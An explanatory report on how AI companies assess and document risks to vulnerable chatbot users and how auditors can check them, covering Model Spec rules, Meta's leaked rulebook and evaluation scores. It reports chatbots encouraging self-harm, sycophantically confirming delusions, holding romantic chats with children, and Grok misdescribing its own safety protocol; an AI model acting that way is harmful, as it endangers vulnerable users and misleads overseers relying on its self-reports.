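# How AI companies assess risks to vulnerable users, and how regulators can audit them

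## Who counts as a vulnerable user, and what is a risk assessment?

AI chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants, while companions such as Replika and Character.AI are marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. By the end of July 2026, sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws, mostly to limit emotional and social harm to users.

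How a company markets an AI product is a poor guide to how people use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general assistants and only 5% had used products built for companionship. A company that runs a general chatbot therefore faces much the same questions about its users as a company that sells a companion chatbot.

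### Lasting, passing and acquired vulnerability

A vulnerable user is someone whom a product is more likely to harm, or would harm more severely, than the average user because of their age, health or circumstances. Vulnerability may be long-term, as with childhood, disability or chronic illness. It may also be temporary, as during a suicidal crisis, a bereavement, or an episode of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a spell of extreme energy and poor judgement). Using the product can also make someone vulnerable, such as when a person who started by asking a chatbot for homework help comes to depend on it emotionally.

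A company can often find out about lasting conditions. It can ask for a date of birth, let a parent link an account or estimate age from behaviour, though children enter false dates and estimates can be wrong. A user with a disability or a long-term illness may mention it once, and a chatbot with memory will store that information.

Companies often have to infer from conversations that a user is vulnerable. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that adolescents tend to disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly, in ambiguous words, or a little at a time across many messages. Psychosis can be even harder to detect, because the person may have no diagnosis to mention. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched an American medical centre's records for patients whose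 psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, and 17 of the 28 it found were in a first psychotic episode. Dependence appears only in the pattern of use over weeks, perhaps as longer sessions, later nights and fewer mentions of other people. The company has the logs, but it must decide which patterns to treat as signs of risk.

For this reason, some researchers treat vulnerability as a feature of a situation rather than a person. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) divides the situation into four elements: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the relationship developing through the exchanges, and the technical setting, such as memory or a companion persona. A system can detect vulnerability from what people write and do, without a diagnosis. Simulations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) support this view, as the pattern of risk varied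 with the simulated user's vulnerability, what that user wanted from the conversation, and the chatbot.

Someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for 15 years is a borderline case of a vulnerable user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives this person a score of zero on a scale that measures how far a user's capacity for independent judgement has weakened. That seems right if the person wants help with a job application. But if they ask about an insulin dose, a wrong answer could do far more damage than it would to most users, and the score would not reflect this.

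Fixed groups are still useful. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) favours the situational view, but calls young people the clearest case for targeted protection. Protections for fixed groups are also easier to check from outside. An inspector can much more easily establish whether a company switched off a feature for under-18s than whether it noticed that a user was in crisis.

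### The main harms

The gravest risk is that a chatbot encourages self-harm. It may supply dangerous information, endorse a user's wish to die, or steer the user away from people who could help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is based on the teenagers' own accounts, not on transcripts of the chats.

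Chatbots can also reinforce delusions, largely through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting.

Sexual content with minors includes explicit conversation and role-play as well as images. JCOTS notes that companion products engage in sexualised conversation more often than general assistants do. Dependence and isolation take longer to develop. Users may neglect friends and family, or grieve when an update changes the chatbot's personality.

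Bad medical advice can hurt anyone, but it hurts ill people most. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports a study in which physicians graded 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

The last harm on the list is exploitation of personal data. People tell chatbots things they would tell a doctor, but American medical privacy rules do not automatically cover these disclosures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that conceptual papers raised data security most often, ahead of false information and bias. The concern in those papers is that companies could train models on the disclosures, sell them, or aim advertising at a weakness the user has revealed.

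### How strong is the evidence that chatbots cause these harms?

The evidence for most of these harms is thin. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes emotional and relational harm across whole populations, partly because the technology is new and many social and psychological factors act at once. Diel and colleagues came to a similar view after sorting 119 papers. Of the 29 empirical papers on chatbots as mental health support, 18 gave a chatbot scripted prompts and graded its replies, which shows what a chatbot can write but not how its replies affect people. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were conceptual. The strongest causal evidence in the review concerns a different problem, the weaker performance of people who have let a chatbot do their thinking.

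Individual cases have driven much of the public concern. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a March 2026 review, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Most such reports rest on journalism, without verified clinical data. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The chatbot may have triggered the illness, worsened it, or merely supplied material for it. Fraser and colleagues call the worst incidents "sentinel events", which reveal plausible ways serious harm can happen but do not prove a general causal link.

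The 28 patients whom Bergson and colleagues identified came from the clinical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, or 0.013% of them. Chatbot use seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and to set off new ones in three. The true number of such patients is probably higher, because doctors can record chatbot use only if they hear about it. A review of records also cannot establish causation.

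Following users over time does not always show whether heavy chatbot use causes unhappiness or results from it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy social use reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the effects were small, and use, time with others and well-being were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could have driven the use. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues discuss, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

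The best causal evidence comes from an experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They altered a language model to create versions ranging from cold to warm, then randomly assigned adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warmer versions, which sought a relationship with the user, raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

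So a company has good grounds to write that relationship-seeking design causes attachment in adults, but no comparable basis for claims about suicide. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective study of how chatbot use affects suicide risk among young people, and nobody could ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might make them worse. For the most severe harms, an assessor has to reason from cases and plausible mechanisms, and should say so in the assessment.

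### A risk assessment, step by step

A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm a product could do, to whom, how likely and severe that harm is, and what reduces it. A June 2026 draft of SB 1119, a California child-safety bill, would have required companies to weigh the likelihood of a "covered harm" (physical, financial, psychological, privacy-related or discriminatory), differences between age groups, the known vulnerabilities of children, data from actual use, and published research (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026).

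A hypothetical company with 200,000 users aged 15 wants to let its chatbot remember details from one conversation to the next. One entry in its risk assessment might read as follows.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot brings up an old disclosure of self-harm in an unrelated conversation |
| Affected group | Users aged 15, above all those who have harmed themselves before |
| Likelihood | In a trial, the memory stored such a disclosure from 3 in 1,000 accounts a month, and the chatbot later raised one in five of them: about 120 accounts a month |
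| Severity | High, since the reminder could restart a crisis while the child is alone |
| Safeguard | A classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) keeps these disclosures out of memory and catches 90% of them in tests |
| Residual risk | About 12 accounts a month |
| Decision | Launch with memory off by default; withdraw it if staff find more than 20 cases in a month |
| Named owner | The head of youth safety, who can withdraw the feature without the product team's consent |

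Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and here it depends almost entirely on the 90% catch rate. If teenagers' messages are less direct than the test examples, that rate could fall to 60%. The residual risk would then be 48 accounts a month, well above the level at which the company promised to withdraw the feature.

The safeguard also creates a hazard. A chatbot that forgets what a user disclosed on Monday may miss the meaning of a vague remark on Tuesday, and Zuromski and colleagues stress that signs of risk can be spread over days or months. A careful assessor would list this hazard separately in the risk assessment.

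Emotional attachment would need a separate entry. JCOTS lists heavy personalisation among the design features that may contribute to manipulation and to the loss of human relationships. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether their model could draw on past conversations, and found that memory mostly made no difference. Their participants were adults in short, supervised sessions, so for 15-year-olds the likelihood should be entered as "unknown" rather than "low".

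The named owner matters because a written decision does not by itself stop a launch. An internal control is a rule, check or assigned responsibility that a company uses to make sure staff follow its policy. In the example, the release software could keep memory off for anyone under 16 until the head of youth safety has signed the assessment.

### Policy, evaluation, monitoring and audit

People often confuse policies, evaluations, monitoring and audits, which produce different evidence. A policy sets out what should happen, for example that the chatbot must not store a minor's disclosure of self-harm. An evaluation measures what happens in a test, for example when staff run 1,000 scripted conversations and count how many disclosures the chatbot stores. Monitoring measures what happens in actual use, when teenagers write in their own words and spelling. An audit is a structured check of the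 company's claims about the other three against evidence, done by someone independent of those who made the claims.

A company could pass its own evaluation and still have a poor record in actual use. Diel and colleagues observe that scripted tests usually start a new chat with no history, whereas real users have past conversations and personal settings that can change the replies.

Not every outside test is an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers developers of the most advanced models, defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. By that standard, a researcher who opens an account and poses as a 15-year-old has done an evaluation rather than an audit. An auditor of the invented company would also ask for the test conversations behind the 90%, the monthly counts since launch,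 and proof that someone acted when a count passed 20.

### Developers and operators

Those records may be split between the developer, which trains the model, and the operator, which makes the chatbot available to the public. California's companion chatbot law places its duties on the operator, whether or not the operator trained the model. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. Many operators of smaller companion apps rent a model from a developer through a programming interface, then add a persona, a memory and an age check. Researchers have begun to study the rented model and the finished app separately. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, from October 2026, compares the two.

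The developer probably has the training records, raw results of pre-release tests and drafts of the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its testing and safeguards. The operator probably has the persona's written instructions, age data, conversation logs, complaints and the risk assessment for each feature. If a companion app tells a 15-year-old to keep a secret from her parents, the operator's instructions may have prompted the reply, or the model may have a general tendency to please users that the developer saw in testing. Fraser and colleagues note that some companion companies also retrain the models they build on, in which case the developer's test results no longer apply to the product the child is using.

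## What do AI companies write down about vulnerable users?

AI companies publish some of what they write about vulnerable users and keep the rest internal. The published documents mostly state intentions. They include rules for how a model should behave, usage policies, plans for protecting teenagers, child safety policies, and the sections of system cards on users' wellbeing. The internal documents, which are closer to the daily work, include detailed rulebooks for the people who train and grade a model, test results, launch reviews, the classifier scores that trigger action, procedures for escalating emergencies, advice from outside experts, and incident logs.

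Much of what outsiders know about the internal documents comes from leaks and official demands. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Josh Hawley (2025) asked Meta for every draft and final version of its chatbot content rules, along with its enforcement playbooks, classifier specifications, refusal policies, guidelines for evaluators, and known gaps. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm, approve characters, and enforce their own rules. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, and xAI. These demands show what investigators expect companies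 to have, which is weaker evidence than the documents themselves. Lawsuits can reveal more, because each side may be able to obtain the other's records before trial.

Companies' public statements also point to internal records. OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, said that staff had identified the cues in a chatbot's replies that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it (The Pioneer, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety protections*). OpenAI probably has a list of those cues. The company has also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To count them, it must have kept some record of each.

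| Document | What it contains | How outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | How a model should respond, and which instructions take priority | Published, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution |
| Usage policy | What users and operators may not do | Published |
| Teen and child safety plans | Extra protections for minors, or proposals to lawmakers | Published |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for a particular model | Published with the model |
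| Content rulebook | Examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies | Leaked from Meta in 2025 |
| Classifier specifications and escalation procedures | What triggers an alert and what staff do next | Hawley demanded Meta's specifications and enforcement playbooks |
| Test and monitoring results | Harm measured before and after launch | System cards give summaries; the FTC demanded more |
| Launch and character reviews | Who approved a feature or persona, and why | The FTC asked how companies approve characters |
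| Expert advice | Comments on drafts and planned features | Companies announce the councils and some of their subjects |
| Incident logs | Serious cases and the company's response | OpenAI's count of referrals implies a record |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to behave

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) groups the principles for under-18s with the hard rules. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT to ignore those principles, the model should refuse.

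OpenAI added those principles in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. The model should take extra care when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, explicit material, harmful substances, risky activities, eating problems or body image. It should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It should urge a teenager in imminent danger to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

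An assessor could check some of these commitments more easily than others. Two careful graders might disagree about whether a reply was condescending to a 16-year-old. The rules for ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, are firmer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats. The Pioneer reports that the chatbot must also not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user or imply that it is conscious, a rule that a tester can check against transcripts.

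In October 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec's guidance for adult users. It extended the self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

A year later OpenAI reorganised the whole document under five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* begins with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the others as honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection explains how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user wants. This could matter a great deal for a teenager who discloses suicidal thoughts gradually,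 if the model treats the earlier remarks as signs of risk and not merely as preferences.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for vulnerable users, whose cases are often ambiguous. For example, a 16-year-old who writes that she is "tired of everything" the night before an exam may be joking, exhausted or suicidal.

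In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should point out consequences and help users reflect, but should not replace their decision with its own prediction of what they would eventually choose. This works well in OpenAI's example of a user who may regret sending an angry email, but less well for someone in a manic episode who wants to spend their savings, because the illness has impaired the capacity for reflection that the model is meant to support. An assessor would want to know how OpenAI instructs its graders to reconcile respect for a user's choices with the guidance on mania.

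Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution gives reasons for its guidance and relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules for each situation. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude.ai service to be adults, but the constitution says minors may still use Claude through apps run by other companies ("operators"). If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate replies, but it should not guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence. When a life is at risk, Claude should direct the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator's instructions. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while helping them find other sources. Users can ask Claude to stop recommending professional help when they discuss personal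 struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference affects how someone could audit each company. An auditor can test a ban on claiming consciousness by counting violations. To test whether Claude judged a user's age sensibly, the auditor needs Anthropic's grading instructions, because there must first be agreement on what a sensible judgement would have been. But no list of rules can anticipate every indirect way a person might reveal a crisis, and a model with good judgement might notice more of them.

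Neither approach guarantees that a model will behave as described. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that the document usually describes behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead. A bad reply could therefore result from a fault in training or from a new rule that the model has not yet been trained to follow. To tell which, an assessor needs the date by which OpenAI expected the model to comply. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so an assessor needs separate documents on memory, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec does not include "every internal policy distinction".

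### Meta's internal rulebook

Those internal distinctions can change the meaning of a public policy. The clearest example is "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document that Reuters revealed on 14 August 2025 in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. The full article, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, describes a document of more than 200 pages that covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

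The rulebook relied largely on examples, many of them very specific, to define what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. For the prompt "kids fighting", it allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic picture of one girl impaling another. The standards set the limit of what a chatbot could produce, so the responses they allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

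Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One permitted reply was addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also barred definitive health advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but Reuters found that they allowed chatbots to generate false medical information. More generally, Meta AI could produce false content if it acknowledged that the content was untrue.

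According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the new version. The Decoder (2025) later reported that Meta had updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

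Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers, though senior staff may have approved a very long document without reading every example. Drafts, comments and approval records could settle the matter. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the passages inexplicable and pointed out that the rulebook repeatedly used children in its examples, although Meta purportedly barred them from its platforms. Those examples suggest that the rulebook's writers expected children to use the platforms anyway.

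The leaked rulebook does not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children, although the *Wall Street Journal* had earlier found chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with teenagers. It does show why an assessor should look beyond the public policy. Someone who read only Meta's ban on sexualising children would have concluded that the company had dealt with the risk, while the instructions for the people training its chatbots permitted some of that behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) commented that he could understand why Meta kept the document confidential, but that documents of this kind are some of the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

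### What six companies publish

Companies differ considerably in how much they tell the public. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2025 and January 2026. All four companies explained little in their technical documents about how they protected individual users. OpenAI's documents covered the widest range of wellbeing issues, including emotional dependency and signs of mental illness. Google's discussed evaluations for child safety, while xAI's concentrated on large-scale harms.

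The researchers also asked the chatbots about their own safety procedures, and the answers show that a chatbot's description of itself can't be treated as a company record. They found no self-harm policy on xAI's website, yet xAI's Grok 4 answered that it followed a specific protocol "every single time" a risk was genuine and imminent. Two OpenAI models gave contradictory answers about privacy. According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trained on conversations only if users opted in, but according to GPT-5, it might do so unless they opted out.

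The entries for Google below, and those for xAI on crisis and dependence, come from that comparison. Character.AI's come from its own announcements.

| Company | Minors | People in crisis | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Under-18 principles (December 2025); ChatGPT for Teens, ages 13 to 17 (August 2026) | Usage policy against promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; guidance on delusions and mania (both October 2025) | Guidance against isolation and emotional reliance (October 2025); no claims of feelings or consciousness to teenagers (August 2026) |
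| Anthropic | Claude.ai for adults only; age-appropriate replies if a user seems to be a minor (January 2026) | Emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk (January 2026) | Emotional support, combined with help to find other support (January 2026) |
| Google | Child safety evaluations in technical documents (January 2026) | Self-harm policy on its website (December 2025) | Not among the wellbeing topics that the comparison found in its technical documents (January 2026) |
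| Meta | Romantic conversations with teenagers blocked (2025); pause on teenagers' access to AI characters announced (January 2026) | Conversations with teenagers about self-harm blocked (2025) | No rule on it in Reuters' account of the leaked rulebook (August 2025) |
| xAI | Minimum age of 13, with a parent's permission required under 18 (2025) | No self-harm policy found on its website (December 2025) | Sycophancy and manipulation discussed as problems of controlling the model (January 2026) |
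| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s (November 2025) | Pop-up message directing users to a suicide helpline (October 2024) | Notice after an hour-long session (announced December 2024) |

AI companies' most detailed commitments concern teenagers. The companies give less attention to adults in crisis, and less still to adults who slowly become dependent. Fraser and colleagues judge OpenAI's self-regulation to be world-leading on unhealthy relationships with chatbots but "light on accountability and transparency". A company with no public rule on dependence may still have a detailed internal one, which, as Meta's rulebook shows, could be better or worse than outsiders would guess.

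It is not always clear from a safety document's title whom it is for. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen American protections against AI-enabled child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces support for investigators and a tool to detect abuse images. Both address grave harms, but neither topic covers how ChatGPT should answer a suicidal 15-year-old. OpenAI has also published teen safety policies for outside developers to use in their products. An app operator that adopted them would still need to record which ones it used and how it adapted them.

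### Expert councils and outside reviewers

Companies often cite outside experts as evidence that they have thought carefully about vulnerable users. OpenAI established an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, the month after the FTC opened its inquiry. The council had eight members, according to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* OpenAI says the council's job is to help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages, and that its work has informed parental controls and notifications to parents.

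OpenAI's Global Physician Network informs safety research and evaluates model behaviour, including how well ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards professional care. The American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed an early draft of the under-18 principles. The online safety organisation ConnectSafely and members of the expert council reviewed guides for parents.

This kind of advice can improve a product. A clinician may know that a teenager's joke about disappearing deserves a follow-up question, which a software engineer might not realize. But the company normally chooses the advisers and decides what to ask them and what to do with the answers. OpenAI describes the council as advisory, and nothing in its announcement of the under-18 principles gives members the power to stop a launch.

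Public endorsements can also be weaker than they seem. In OpenAI's announcement, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to take developmentally appropriate precautions and to be more protective of younger users, but he did not say whether OpenAI's draft did this. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the APA offered "important insights for the long term", but did not list the APA's recommendations there or explain which ones it had accepted.

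An assessor would therefore need the company's question to its experts, the draft they saw, their written advice, and the company's response to each point. Suppose a council recommended alerting parents whenever a child mentioned self-harm, and the company decided to alert them only when the danger seemed immediate. The company might have had a good reason, such as protecting children from abusive parents. But it could truthfully say that experts had "informed" the alerts whether or not it followed their advice, so parents couldn't learn about the disagreement from that statement.

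### What a published policy leaves out

Thresholds are probably the most important omission. OpenAI (2025) has described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, supported by human review. A classifier usually produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. Suppose there are 1,000 messages from people in crisis among a million ordinary ones. With a high threshold, the system might catch 600 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 50 others. With a lower one, it might catch 900 and wrongly flag 5,000. A company could truthfully publish the sentence "we detect signs of distress" with either threshold, but the higher one would miss four times as many messages from people in crisis.

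Published totals have a similar problem. Rijo observes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200 law enforcement referrals. Without earlier figures, the number of accounts reviewed and the standard for making a referral, readers cannot tell whether the total reflects more dangerous behaviour, a lower threshold or more reviewers. OpenAI has begun to publish more. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that the company had released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Community Safety Report will follow in 2027. Those reports will be much more useful if they include denominators and define what they count.

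Policies also tend to omit safeguards that the company considered and rejected. OpenAI publishes successive versions of the Model Spec, so the public can see when a rule changed, but not the alternatives that never reached the published text. If, for example, staff proposed turning off memory for all teenagers, an assessor should know why the company decided against it, what evidence it used, and whether it chose a weaker measure instead. Hawley's request for every draft and marked-up version of Meta's rulebook would help recover this kind of history.

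An assessor might also find disagreements among staff in the same records. OpenAI says that anyone in the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and that staff often reach real consensus once they have written down the trade-offs precisely. The word "often" implies that they sometimes still disagree. A child safety specialist's unresolved objection would help an assessor find the weakest part of a policy, even if the company was right to overrule it.

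Public documents rarely identify who made a decision. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* found that none of the four company websites it examined named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI. OpenAI attributes approval of Model Spec updates to "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". Meta's leaked rulebook was more specific, listing the chief ethicist and the departments that had approved it. But the list does not show who read the passages about children, who could have removed them, or who was responsible for checking that the chatbots followed the rules.

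Companies have some legitimate reasons for keeping these details private. Publishing an exact threshold could help people avoid detection, and staff may write less candidly if they expect their objections to be reported in the news. Letting a regulator read the records in confidence avoids the first problem but only partly solves the second, because employees may still worry that a frank warning will later appear in a lawsuit.

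## How do companies test a model before release?

Before release, companies check whether a model follows their policy on vulnerable users mainly by running evaluations and comparing its scores with the previous model's. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published its methods and many of its scores since October 2025.

### From a policy to a release decision

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a cycle in which staff define a harm, start measuring it, check their definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and measure again. The steps for a single release are roughly as follows.

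1. Staff turn the policy into a definition of an unacceptable answer. OpenAI writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. One of its examples concerns a user who would rather talk to AI than to people. The chatbot should reply warmly, but make clear that it is there to add to human company and not to replace it.
2. Clinicians and policy staff write or choose test conversations. OpenAI models many of its tests on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the 2025 work, some of them by writing ideal replies.
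3. Engineers run the model on the conversations, and have to choose its settings. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August 2026, they ran the safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning, which gives the model the least time to "think", because most people use ChatGPT that way.
4. Human experts or another AI model score each reply against the definition.
5. Staff compare the scores with the previous model's on the same test, and work out whether any difference is too large to be chance.
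6. Managers decide whether to release the model, retrain it, or add a safeguard outside it.

The release decision is the part of the process that outsiders can see least. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives numerical thresholds for high biological capability, such as 31% on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI says it wants the model's underlying behaviour on self-harm and emotional reliance to meet "our safety bar", but it gives no score that would stop a release. The main standard is then the previous model, which a new model can match while still performing badly.

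### What a compliance score means

The usual metric is the share of answers that comply with the company's policy. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 66 of them break that policy, it scores 93.4%, which OpenAI reports as 0.934.

A model's score depends heavily on which conversations the company puts in the test. Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations and one of every five hard ones, where the user hints at suicide or asks in disguised terms for help with a plan. Its failure rate on the test could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, depending on the mix of ordinary and hard conversations.

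| Conversations in the test | Unacceptable answers per 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 1 | 99.9% |
| As in real use, if 5 in 1,000 are hard | 2 | 99.8% |
| Half ordinary, half hard | About 100 | 90% |
| All hard | 200 | 80% |

Companies have good reason to choose hard cases, because a test on which every model scores 99.9% can't show which model is better. OpenAI introduced its current tests because models had nearly reached the top score on the earlier ones. It warns repeatedly that error rates on the hard tests do not represent ordinary use, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one in five distressed users gets a harmful answer.

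But building a test from the old model's failures also exaggerates the new model's improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail 2,000 of 10,000 hard conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the company tests both on the 2,000 conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 80%. This effect is probably present to some degree in OpenAI's comparisons. An assessor could check by adding hard conversations that staff chose without looking at either model's answers.

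A compliance score can also reward too much caution. A chatbot that answered every mention of sadness with a hotline number might break no rules, but it would be useless to a teenager who wanted to talk about a parent's death. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, and presents a broader test made up of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

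### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's 2025 report covered an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and scored the replies automatically. Clinicians separately compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of non-compliant answers had fallen in actual use.

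| Area | Automated score before the update | Automated score after | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Actual use: fewer non-compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | About 80% |

For psychosis and mania, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. Non-compliant answers fell by 89% in the automated test (from 73% to 8% of the total), 65% in actual use and 39% in the clinicians' comparison. These figures are compatible because they come from different conversations and the clinicians' comparison used a different baseline model. Someone who saw only that compliance rose from 27% to 92% in the automated test would probably expect a greater improvement than the clinicians found.

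The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. How good that is depends on how many answers they rejected, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each rejected half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

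Statisticians correct for luck with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

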